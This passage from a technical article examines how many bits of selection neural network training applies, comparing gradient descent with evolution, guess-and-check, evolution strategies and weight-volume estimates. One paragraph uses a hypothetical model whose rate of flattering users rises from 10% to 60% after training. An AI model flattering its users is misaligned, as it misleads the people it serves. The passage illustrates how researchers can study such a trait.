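The result assumes that fitness stays fixed, the genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers, mutations are vanishingly small and symmetric, a single parent has two offspring, and genes never mix. Sourbut says that none of these assumptions is wholly true in nature. If mutations favour some directions, the average step no longer follows the fitness gradient. If fitness depends on the rest of the population, the process is more like self-play, in which a system trains against versions of itself.

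He can relax the assumption about population size in two ways. The population can be large if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one arises. Several mutations can also spread at once if genes eventually mix throughout the population, which prevents separate species from forming.

### The dispute over equivalence

Sourbut described his result as an equivalence between natural selection and stochastic gradient descent under certain conditions. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objected that the noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from the random batches of examples, while the noise in Sourbut's model comes from random mutations.

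Suppose half of the examples in a dataset push two weights up, the other half push both down, and the slope over the full dataset is zero for both weights. Gradient descent moves the two weights together, whichever batch comes next. In Sourbut's model, a mutation that raises one weight and lowers the other is as likely to arise as one that raises both, and as likely to survive because the slope is zero.

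The difference affects the count of bits. If the four combinations of up and down for the two weights count equally, gradient descent uses only two of them, which takes 1 bit, while Sourbut's model uses all four and takes none. Selection for lower loss can't explain the extra bit, because no combination is better than another on the full dataset.

Sourbut liked the example but thought a more detailed model of evolution could reproduce it. In such a model, survival could depend on which environments occur, just as a gradient step depends on which examples are in the batch. He thought the noise was a minor detail for the conclusions people want to draw. nostalgebraist replied that whether a detail is minor depends on the conclusion, and that a true equivalence would spare people from checking.

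Another objection concerned the size of the steps. In plain gradient descent, doubling the slope doubles the step. The gentle survival rule in the example above behaves almost the same way, with the average step rising from 0.005 to about 0.01 when the slope doubles. With the strict rule, every step is 0.005 long regardless of the slope. nostalgebraist also argued that the gradient's appearance in the result is unsurprising. Mutations have no preferred direction, so for very small steps only the slope of the fitness function can supply one. By that standard, nearly every local search method would be equivalent to gradient descent.

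They also disagreed about populations. nostalgebraist expected a population spread over part of a network's loss landscape to split quickly into separate groups, so that it would resemble many runs of gradient descent instead of one. Sourbut's model avoids this by assuming that genes mix throughout the population. He considered speciation irrelevant to the comparison because gradient descent has nothing like it.

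Sourbut later accepted that calling his models "SGD" without qualification could mislead, and placed them in the broader class of stochastic gradient methods. He still considered the proof about the average step uncontroversial, and the criticism does not refute it. But the noise matters for measuring selection, because the number of bits depends on the whole distribution of steps and the proof determines only their average direction.

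Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, prove a result that avoids the problem of correlated weights. They compare a gradient step with algorithms that try random changes to a network, measure the loss after each change separately on the same batch of examples, and keep the best. As the number of tries goes to infinity and the allowed size of a change goes to zero, the best change converges on average to the gradient step, provided the loss is locally smooth and its slope isn't zero.

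Because both methods use the same batch, both would move nostalgebraist's two weights together. However, choosing the best of N changes takes log₂ N bits, which grows without limit as N grows. If this equivalence is used to count gradient descent's bits, every step takes infinitely many. Kucharavy and colleagues write that an infinite population is neither realistic nor necessary in practice, which may well be true for training a network. But counting bits with a finite population requires deciding how close the best change must be to the gradient step.

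A population can also climb a slope as a whole. If its members vary and the fitter ones leave more offspring, the population's average moves uphill by its variance times the slope of log fitness. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) uses this to interpret gradient descent as the movement of a population, with the variance acting as the learning rate. To simulate asexual evolution faithfully, gradient descent also needs added noise, with variance equal to the variance of new mutations minus any increase in the population's own variance. Ordinary training doesn't add this noise. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, also needs a change to its momentum term, which carries over part of the earlier steps.

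Under this interpretation, the population before selection serves as the candidate set. In the earlier example with a loss of w² and a learning rate of 0.1, one step moved the weight from 3 to 2.4. Imagine a bell-curve population centred on 3 with a variance of 0.1, and let log fitness be minus the loss. If we treat the slope as constant across the population, selection moves the average by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, exactly as gradient descent does. The KL divergence of the new population from the old one is

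0.6² / (2 × 0.1) = 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits

But a narrower population under stronger selection can move by the same amount. If the variance is 0.01 and log fitness is minus ten times the loss, the average still moves by 0.01 × 60 = 0.6, but the divergence is now 18 nats, or 26 bits. The learning rate fixes only the product of the variance and the strength of selection. Since gradient descent has no actual population, we can't measure anything to determine which figure is right.

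### Counting the bits in one step

If gradient descent chooses among all the small steps it could take, we can calculate how narrow that choice is. In a network with a million weights, the candidates could be steps of one small, fixed length in every direction, all weighted equally. The cosine of the angle between a step and the steepest downhill direction measures how effectively the step lowers the loss. A step with a cosine of 0.01 lowers the loss 1% as much as an equally long step straight downhill.

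Kucharavy and colleagues give the formula for the share of directions within an angle α of the gradient step when there are n weights:

share = ½ I((n − 1)/2, ½), evaluated at sin²α

Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which standard statistical software can compute. With a million weights, the cosine of a random direction has a distribution very close to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n = 0.001. A cosine of 0.01 is therefore ten standard deviations above the mean. The probability of a cosine at least that large is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, and minus log₂ of this is about 77 bits.

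This is a result of geometry alone, so it holds for any network with a million weights and a non-zero slope. Changing the number of weights or the cosine has a large effect:

| Number of weights | Cosine of at least | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 77 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | about 7,300 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | about 7,200 |

An exact gradient step has a cosine of 1. Only one direction achieves this, and its share of all directions is zero, so the number of bits is infinite. This number depends on which slope we use. A plain gradient step follows the slope for its own batch exactly but usually follows the slope for the full dataset only roughly, so the same step can take infinitely many bits by the batch slope and a finite number by the full-dataset slope.

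Suppose a method proposes one random step and then accepts or rejects it. The decision has two outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit of information on average. If the step is very small, about half of all directions lower the loss, and accepting only those takes 1 bit. Reaching a cosine of 0.01 by guessing would take about 10²³ proposals on average. The best of a billion proposals would typically have a cosine of only about 0.006.

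The 77 bits therefore measure how much guessing gradient descent avoids by calculating the slope. They don't show that it made 77 yes-or-no decisions, or that it examined and rejected 10²³ alternatives. One could also count only the steps that training could have taken. Once the weights, the batch and the learning rate are fixed, plain gradient descent has only one possible step, so choosing it takes 0 bits.

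If each of 10,000 steps takes 77 bits, the sum of 770,000 bits measures how narrow the path was, not how rare the final network is. For example, with the loss w² again and a learning rate of 1, a weight of 3 moves to 3 − 6 = −3, then back to 3, and keeps alternating forever. If each step counts as a choice between two directions, it takes 1 bit, so 1,000 steps add up to 1,000 bits but leave the network as it was.

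### Does the sceptical conclusion follow?

The claim that gradient descent supplies neither candidates nor a weighting is well supported. The comparisons with evolution produce numbers only after someone adds a mutation size, a survival rule, a number of tries or a population variance. Even for a single step, defensible choices give results from 0 bits to infinitely many.

The sceptic's conclusion is too strong, though. The premises show only that there is no number without a comparison set and a weighting. Once we state both, the fraction and the number of bits are facts about the network, even if training never visited the other members of the set. Similarly, a train has a speed only relative to something, but once we choose the platform, anyone can check the train's speed.

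The sceptic could answer that the number then reflects the choice of comparison far more than the training. This is a fair complaint about the 77 bits, which depend heavily on the number of weights. It is weaker when the training method supplies the comparison, as when a developer keeps the best of several real networks, or when the comparison suits the question. For example, a developer who wants to know how far fine-tuning has changed a language model's answers has an obvious reason to compare them with the starting model's answers.

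Some comparisons also have the same result under every weighting. On Yudkowsky's measure, a network with a lower loss never gets fewer bits than one with a higher loss, because every network at least as good as the first is also at least as good as the second. The difference in bits still depends on the weighting, and can range from almost zero to very large.

The argument also does not show that training has no effect on a trait. If a model flatters its users 10% of the time before training and 60% of the time afterwards, the behaviour has become more common, and researchers don't need a list of alternative networks to see that. Repeating the training without the reward for flattery could test whether the reward caused the increase. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has separate objections to arguments that infer a trait from the reward without such a test.

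## Training methods whose candidates can be listed

Some training methods, unlike gradient descent, produce candidates and discard most of them. We can count the bits of selection in these methods directly, then compare the result with a network trained by gradient descent on the same task.

The simplest is guess-and-check. It sets all the weights at random, tests the network on the training data, and starts again if the network makes a mistake. If a share p of all candidates passes the test, finding one takes 1/p draws on average, so

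bits of selection = log₂(1/p) = log₂(average number of draws)

A single search gives only a rough estimate of this number. The search has about a 10% chance of succeeding within a tenth of the average number of draws, and about a 5% chance of needing more than three times the average. The log of the number of draws is therefore usually within about three bits of the correct value.

### Guessing weights until they fit

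In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained small image classifiers this way. Their networks had just over 10,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A search ended when a network classified every training image correctly. The tasks had two classes of image, 2 to 32 training images and 10,000 test images.

Guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical beyond this scale. If a random network labelled each image by an independent coin flip, 1 in 2³² networks would fit 32 images, so finding one would take 32 bits of selection, or about 4.3 billion draws. Fitting 64 images would take 64 bits, and fitting 32 images in ten classes would take 106. Real networks don't label images independently, so these figures are only a rough guide.

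Chiang and colleagues found that the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained by gradient descent when both had the same training loss. When the losses weren't matched, gradient descent did much better, because most guessed networks that fit the data have a relatively high loss. Chiang and colleagues also had to rescale the weights before comparing losses, because once a network classifies every training image correctly, making its weights larger lowers the loss.

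Classifying every training image correctly and matching gradient descent's loss take different numbers of bits of selection. Suppose 1 in 2²⁰ random networks classifies every training image correctly, but only 1 in 2³⁰ also has a loss as low as gradient descent reached. Stopping at the first network that classifies every image correctly takes 20 bits, while matching gradient descent's loss as well takes 30.

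Networks of the same design could fit all the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, so fitting the training images did not force these networks to generalise. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that most of the weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so one of these picked at random probably will too. They also trained networks on larger training sets, using methods such as Pattern Search, which changes one weight at a time. These networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis.

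In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky studied matrix factorisation, a common simplified model of neural networks, and proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. They believe this is the first case where guess-and-check is provably worse than gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues had found that wider networks did better, so the effect of width probably depends on the kind of network and data.

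Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered a network drawn uniformly from all those of a given size that fit n training examples. Let W be the number of units in each layer and D the number of layers. If a smaller network with w units in each of d layers can produce the correct labels, the error rate of the random network is, with high probability, at most about

wdWD / n

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With W = 1,000, D = 10, w = 10 and d = 3, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. One can build the small network into the large one in an enormous number of ways, so networks that compute nearly the right function fill a relatively large volume.

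Guess-and-check needs fewer examples to generalise when the right function has more volume, meaning that a larger share of random networks compute it. Suppose 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ random networks computes the right function, so that finding one takes 1,000 bits of selection. A network that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs fits 100,000 random examples with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2¹⁴⁵⁰. Among the networks that fit, those that compute the right function should therefore outnumber those that are wrong on more than 1% of inputs by at least about 2⁴⁵⁰ to 1.

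This is a good use for a measurement in bits, but it applies to a learner that would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ draws, which Madhow and Wang say is infeasible. The argument covers gradient descent only if the networks that gradient descent finds resemble random draws from all the networks that fit the data, and the theorem doesn't show that they do.

### Averaging over a population

Evolution strategies also test randomly changed networks, but they combine the results instead of keeping a winner. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step they made 30 copies of the model, added different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored the copies on the task. They then updated the original:

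new weights = old weights + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here N is 30, α is the learning rate and εᵢ is the noise for copy i, before scaling to the chosen size. Zᵢ is copy i's score, in standard deviations above or below the average of the 30 copies. Each copy always output its most probable next token, so differences in score came only from the weights.

Keeping only the best of 30 copies would apply log₂ 30, or 4.9, bits of selection per step, but the weighted average doesn't keep any of them. A copy that scores two standard deviations above average moves the model towards that copy's noise, and one that scores two below moves the model away from its noise just as strongly. Some of the weights are therefore negative, so we can't treat them as probabilities and calculate a KL divergence either.

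The average can also point in a much better direction than the best copy. For example, if a model has a million weights and its score rises steadily in one direction and doesn't change in any other, the noise in the best of 30 copies typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with the uphill direction, while the weighted average has a cosine of about 0.0055. Only about 1 in 46 million random directions is that good, so finding one by guessing takes about 25 bits of selection. The average needs only 30 copies because it uses all 30 scores, whereas keeping the best copy uses only which one scored highest.

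Keeping the best copy would raise the score more than averaging in this example, because Qiu and colleagues made each averaged step only about an eleventh as long as the noise in one copy. But it would also keep all of that copy's sideways noise, which is harmless here but can do harm in a real model.

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. They compared evolution strategies with two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. GRPO generates several answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. On a 3-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family, training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5% with evolution strategies, 20.1% with PPO and at most 32.5% with GRPO. Across seven models, the average gain was 36.4 percentage points with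 evolution strategies, 17.9 with PPO and 21.4 with the better version of GRPO.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead found that GRPO did better than evolution strategies in seven of eight comparisons, usually by less than five points. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, their GRPO run reached 56.4%, while Qiu and colleagues had reported at most 14.8% for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the disagreement. It seems too early to say that either method is generally more accurate.

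Evolution strategies and GRPO can reach similar accuracy with clearly different weights. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown and reached 75.1% with 100 steps of evolution strategies and 74.5% with GRPO. The evolution strategy moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO did, in a nearly perpendicular direction. It changed almost all of them noticeably, while GRPO left about 88% almost unchanged.

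Hoy and colleagues explain most of this distance as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the task, the noise never averages out completely, and after T steps with d weights the squared distance is about

α²dT / N

With the paper's learning rate of 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies, the formula predicts a distance of 87. The measured distance was 87.28. After 400 steps over four tasks, the formula predicts 173, and the measured distance was 173.00.

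The formula doesn't depend on how well the copies did, because the update standardises their scores. The model would have moved about as far if the scores had been random numbers, so distance in weight space is a bad measure of selection here. Under the bell-curve prior from Christiano's discussion, the number of bits grows with the squared distance. This would assign the evolution strategy about 7,600 times as many bits as GRPO for nearly the same accuracy on Countdown.

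### Random changes to a pretrained model

Guess-and-check is far more practical if the guesses start from a pretrained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to all the weights of such models and measured how often this improved them. They define the solution density for a margin m as

δ(m) = probability that (score after the change ≥ original score + m)

The noise on each weight is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.005. With this noise as the reference distribution, −log₂ δ(m) is the optimisation power of improving the score by m.

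Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models. They report the share that did at least as well as the original model on Countdown and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The bits follow from those shares:

| Task | 0.5 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0%, probably at least 7.4 bits | 64%, or 0.64 bits |
| Countdown | 8%, or 3.6 bits | 60%, or 0.74 bits |

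If random changes were as likely to help as to hurt, matching the original would take 1 bit. Matching the largest model takes less than that, so most of its randomly changed copies do at least as well as it does. Each model is compared with its own original score, so the two columns don't describe the same accuracy. The number of bits also depends on the size of the noise, because with hardly any noise every copy would behave like the original and matching it would take 0 bits.

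The same search fails when it starts from weights without pretraining. Gan and Isola made 3,000 guesses on Countdown, kept the best 50 networks and combined their answers by voting, but accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. Presumably no guess came close to the 32-billion-parameter model's score. If so, the result shows only that success takes at least about 10 bits, but the true figure is surely much higher. For a test with 100 questions, one-token answers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, getting every answer right would take about 1,660 bits if a random network chose its answers independently and uniformly. Estimating the real figure for networks this rare requires methods other than sampling.

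The 0.74 bits for Countdown leave out everything that pretraining contributed. Gan and Isola report that in 2001 Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found that random guessing could solve some benchmark problems of the time, and concluded that the benchmarks were too easy. In 2026 guessing works on harder problems because pretraining has already brought the starting point close to a good solution.

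Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It tests 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. On Countdown, RandOpt raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 10.8% to 63.6%. With the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, RandOpt reached 85.0%, compared with 69.0% for PPO and 68.5% for GRPO. However, the models trained with these two reinforcement learning methods answered only once, and with 50 votes each they reached about 79%.

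Some of the improvement was also just better formatting. In a GSM8K test, the 50 copies together answered 86.7% of questions correctly. Of those 86.7 points, 19.0 came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from questions it had got wrong.

RandOpt's selection can be counted in several ways, even with every candidate listed. Each chosen copy is in the top 1%, which takes 6.6 bits. Choosing only the best copy would take 12.3 bits. Choosing one particular group of 50 copies takes about 400 bits.

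The count also depends on when the selection happens. To match RandOpt's budget, Gan and Isola ran evolution strategies with 30 copies for 167 steps, a total of 5,010 tests. If a method kept only the best copy at each step, it would apply about 820 bits of selection over the run. Selecting the best of 5,010 copies all at once uses the same number of tests but applies only 12.3 bits.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then got most of them without changing any weights. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Dufour and colleagues added a fixed random number to each token's score, tested 1,000 such sets of numbers, and again kept 50 and took a vote. They also tried simply sampling answers from the original model and voting, with no selection among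 candidates. These are their results for OLMo-3, where MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Method | Bits per kept candidate | Countdown | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Random changes to weights, best 50 of 5,000 | 6.6 | 91.7% | 80.7% |
| Random changes to token scores, best 50 of 1,000 | 4.3 | 90.7% | 81.3% |
| Sampling and voting | 0 | 92.1% | 77.7% |

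On a strong model, most of the gain seems to come from voting over varied answers. Selection matters more for weaker models, where many candidates are bad. Gan and Isola reported only 66.8% on Countdown for sampling and voting with the same model, which made RandOpt look much more necessary than it does here.

Dufour and colleagues don't claim that the region around pretrained weights lacks useful structure. Gan and Isola measured density by testing one changed copy at a time, so the results on voting don't refute their figures. But a high density of better-scoring copies doesn't show that those copies are experts with new skills.

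### Counting any method as if it had guessed

We can assign any training method an equivalent number of random draws, even if it made no guesses. This number is 2 to the power of Yudkowsky's optimisation power for the network the method produced.

If 1 in a million randomly changed copies of Hoy and colleagues' original model would reach 74.5% on Countdown, as their GRPO model did, then the GRPO model gets about 20 bits of selection. The evolution strategy's model reached 75.1%, and if that score is hardly any rarer, it also gets about 20 bits. The evolution strategy tested only 3,000 copies rather than a million, and GRPO tested none, following the slope of its objective instead.

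The 20 bits would still help someone decide whether to guess, since they correspond to about a million tests, which may be feasible. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the figure is 0.74 bits, so fewer than two guesses are enough on average to match its original score. At 1,660 bits, guessing is infeasible, but gradient descent may still find the answer easily.

Networks trained with equal numbers of bits can also differ in other respects. When Hoy and colleagues trained on four tasks in a row, the evolution strategy's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, the evolution strategy's score rose by 2.2 points and GRPO's fell by 1.3. Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged earlier abilities while GRPO largely preserved them. A count based only on accuracy in the new task would not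 reflect these differences.

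## Random initialisation as the reference: how rare a trained network is

Counting how many random draws a network is worth requires a rule for making the draws. Every training run that starts from scratch already has one, because a program draws the starting weights at random, usually from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) or a uniform distribution. One proposal is to use this initialisation distribution as the reference. The candidates are then all the weight settings that the program could have drawn, each weighted by its probability, and

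bits of selection = −log₂ (probability that a random draw is at least as good as the trained network)

This is Yudkowsky's measure with a particular choice of weighting. It partly answers the objection that gradient descent supplies no candidates and no weighting, because every run begins with a draw from a definite distribution, even though the gradient steps themselves supply neither.

The practical difficulty is that the probability is usually far too small to find by guess-and-check, so it requires an indirect estimate.

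### Measuring a region that no sample would hit

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure a region of weight space around one trained network, the anchor, where the network's outputs stay close to the anchor's. They measure closeness by the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs, averaged over a set of inputs, usually with a cutoff of 0.01 nats. The region extends from the anchor along every straight line until the divergence first reaches the cutoff. The anchor's local volume is the region's probability under the reference distribution.

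This region excludes networks that have an equally low loss but make different mistakes, although the definition of selection would include them. Scherlis and Belrose also define a loss-based version, but they focus on the KL version because its region is more compact and easier to measure.

The basic method has three steps:

1. Pick a random direction in weight space.
2. Move away from the anchor in that direction until the divergence reaches the cutoff, and record the distance r.
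3. Repeat this for many directions and average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights.

With a uniform weighting, the volume is

volume = (A/n) × average of rⁿ

where A is the surface area of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. For two weights, A is 2π and the formula gives π times the average of r², which is the area of a circle if r is the same in every direction.

This method is right on average, but a typical estimate for a large network is too small by millions of orders of magnitude. A direction that is twice as long as another contributes 2ⁿ times as much volume, so most of the volume can lie in a few very long directions that a random sample almost never includes.

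Suppose there are 1,000 weights, and the region is an ellipsoid that extends 10 from its centre along half of its axes and 1 along the other half. Its volume is 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1. Nearly every random direction mixes all the axes roughly evenly, and the short axes keep the distance to the boundary down to about 1.407. The estimated volume is therefore 1.407¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁸, times that of the ball. This is too small by a factor of about 10³⁵², which makes the number of bits about 1,170 too high.

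Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with importance sampling, which picks long directions more often and then corrects for the oversampling. They take a random direction of length 1, stretch it along the axes they expect to be long, and shrink it along the others, choosing the factors so that the transformation preserves volume. If the resulting vector has length s, they measure r along it and average (r/s)ⁿ instead of rⁿ. In the example, stretching by √10 along the long axes and shrinking by the same factor along the short ones makes every ray give exactly 10⁵⁰⁰.

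In a real network, the region is long in directions where changing the weights barely affects the outputs. Calculating the curvature for every pair of weights would identify these directions, but there are far too many pairs except in very small networks. Scherlis and Belrose instead reuse the running averages of each weight's squared gradient that the Adam optimiser already keeps. These averages roughly indicate how sensitive the network is to each weight.

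They can also tell which of two such estimates is better without knowing the true volume. An estimate that is never negative and is right on average has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of being 2²⁰ times too large, so it will almost never make the count more than 20 bits too low. No similar limit applies to underestimates, so the larger estimate is nearly always more accurate.

They tested the method on a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, an image classifier with 3.4 million, and Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million. For the digit classifier, using each weight's own curvature or Adam's averages helped considerably, but the full curvature matrix hardly helped, which surprised them. For the two larger networks, Adam's averages gave volumes several standard deviations above most of the uncorrected estimates.

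The estimated probability of drawing Pythia 31M, within the cutoff, is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. This is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, so writing down the whole network would take fewer bits. The estimate can exceed the storage size because a bell curve gives very little probability to weights that end up far from its centre. The estimated number of bits may also be much too high.

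Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are. Most of the likely errors make the number of bits too high. The rays may still miss the longest directions, and the method leaves out similar networks elsewhere in weight space, as well as equally good networks that behave differently. The figure of 1.2 billion bits is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the amount of selection.

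The count also depends on the cutoff. For Pythia, the measured volume varied roughly as the cutoff to the power of n/2, so halving the cutoff to 0.005 nats would add about 15 million bits.

Comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the totals. Scherlis and Belrose trained a "poisoned" image classifier, adding a term to the loss that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. The classifier fitted the training data but generalised badly, and its final local volume was smaller than that of a normally trained network. Its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps. Around the same time, the losses on the validation images and the separate set diverged sharply.

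*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also finds that poisoned solutions have much smaller volumes, which supports the volume hypothesis. But it points out that the hypothesis doesn't require each good solution to be large. Many small regions that generalise equally well can add up to a large volume, and measuring the volume around one anchor would miss this.

### Whether gradient descent lands where random draws would

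A trained network is rare among random draws partly because it fits the training data, and partly because it computes one particular function out of all those that fit. The bits add up:

total bits = −log₂ P(fits the data) − log₂ P(this function, given that it fits)

If, among the functions that fit the training data, gradient descent found each one with the same probability as random draws of the parameters, it would apply no selection beyond fitting the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this on small networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021).

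In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions. They trained the network a million times from different random weights, stopping each run once it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each function appeared.

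They couldn't draw enough random networks that fit 10,000 images, so they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process conditioned on the training data. This model gives the distribution of functions exactly for infinitely wide random networks and approximately for wide finite ones.

Gradient descent and random draws had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws, and the two probabilities for a function typically agreed to within a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. The average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random draws.

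These figures give a lower limit on how much selection gradient descent added. If we put the 913 shared functions in one group and all other functions in another, the KL divergence of the training runs from the random draws is about 0.1 bits. The divergence over individual functions is at least this large, though the close agreement suggests it is still small.

The match fails when some training labels are wrong. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the labels and used 50 test images, the shared functions still accounted for 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. The same calculation gives at least 4.6 bits. This extra selection did not reduce the average error, which was 13.4% for gradient descent and 5.80% for random draws.

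Mingard and colleagues' explanation is that random draws normally favour simple functions by so many orders of magnitude that the details of training make little difference. Random labels weaken this bias, so those details matter more.

Training settings also matter for clean data. With Adam and a common classification loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate at the larger batch size reduced it to 2.14%. With squared-error loss, larger batches generalised better. Mingard and colleagues consider these effects secondary, but the evidence comes from small two-class tasks, at most 100 test images, and an approximation to random sampling.

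### Why the path can matter

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* presents simple cases where gradient descent and random sampling produce different results. A direction in weight space is degenerate if the loss has no curvature along it, so small movements in that direction hardly change the loss. The post studies loss landscapes with only one or two weights, so we can see exactly where training goes.

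In one example, every point on a line has the lowest possible loss, but one point is more degenerate than the others and so has more low-loss parameter settings around it. If we weight settings by how well they fit the data, the weight concentrates around this point as the amount of data grows. Gradient descent also ends up there if the loss curves upward on either side of the line, because batch noise pushes the parameters off the line and they move a little closer to this point on the way back.

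In another landscape, the line is degenerate in both directions. Gradient descent gets stuck along the line before reaching the special point, even though nothing blocks the way.

A model with one weight, w, shows why. Suppose the correct output is zero apart from random noise. If the model outputs w times its input, the loss on each noisy batch has a nonzero slope at w = 0, so gradient descent moves the weight. If it outputs w² times its input, the slope at w = 0 is exactly zero on every batch, however noisy the data, so gradient descent can't leave that point.

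These examples show that a region with a larger volume isn't always more likely to be reached. But they are far simpler than real networks, and the post acknowledges that developers typically stop training large language models before the models settle at a minimum. *My impression of singular learning theory* raises a related doubt. It accepts that gradient descent may favour broad regions in general, but sees no mechanism that would draw it to the special points where several broad regions meet.

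The noise in gradient descent may itself make some solutions more likely than others. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) finds that this noise draws networks towards simpler subnetworks, in which some units vanish or duplicate others. Predicting this effect requires knowing how training moves through weight space as well as how much volume each solution has.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) supports a qualified version of Mingard and colleagues' claim. It models the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material. It finds that if training settles into a stable distribution within a region, that distribution resembles random sampling conditioned on the data, but with the data's influence rescaled and a correction for how accessible each part of the region is.

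The amount of data may also explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, estimated how many settings of small binary networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Gradient learning generalised better than random sampling, but its advantage usually shrank as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues similarly found closer agreement with 20,000 training images than with 1,000.

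### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, studies models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. It measures the region around a network by how fast the region's volume shrinks as we lower the allowed loss, rather than by its total volume.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take a minimum of the loss and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of it. For small ε,

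V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient and c is a constant. Some minima also need a logarithmic factor. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so reaching the smaller region takes λ more bits.

Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each have two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, the good settings form a cross along the two axes, and λ is 1/4. With both weights uniform between −1 and 1, the bits are:

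| Loss | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00000625 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 13.6 | 17.6 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1/4 |

The second ε is a sixteenth of the first, which is four halvings, so the bits rise by about 4 × λ.

If the loss curves upward in every direction, λ is half the number of weights. Degenerate directions lower λ, so Lau and colleagues treat a lower λ as a sign of a simpler network.

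However, λ doesn't give the total number of bits. Multiplying the first loss by 100 divides the area of the disc by 100 at every ε, which adds 6.6 bits, but λ is still 1.

But λ is less sensitive to how we parameterise the network. Lau and colleagues prove that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables near the minimum. This result doesn't cover the earlier square-root example, because the square root is infinitely steep at zero.

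λ can be estimated by taking noisy gradient steps around the trained weights, with a pull back towards them, and measuring the average rise in loss. The estimates agreed well with the known values for simplified, linear networks of up to 100 million weights.

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimated λ and higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. A count of bits based only on training loss would therefore miss a difference that affects how well the network generalises. Nobody knows the true λ for ResNet18, so they only compare the estimates with each other.

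*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* tracks the coefficient as a language model trains, on the premise that changes in degeneracy accompany changes in the model's internal structure.

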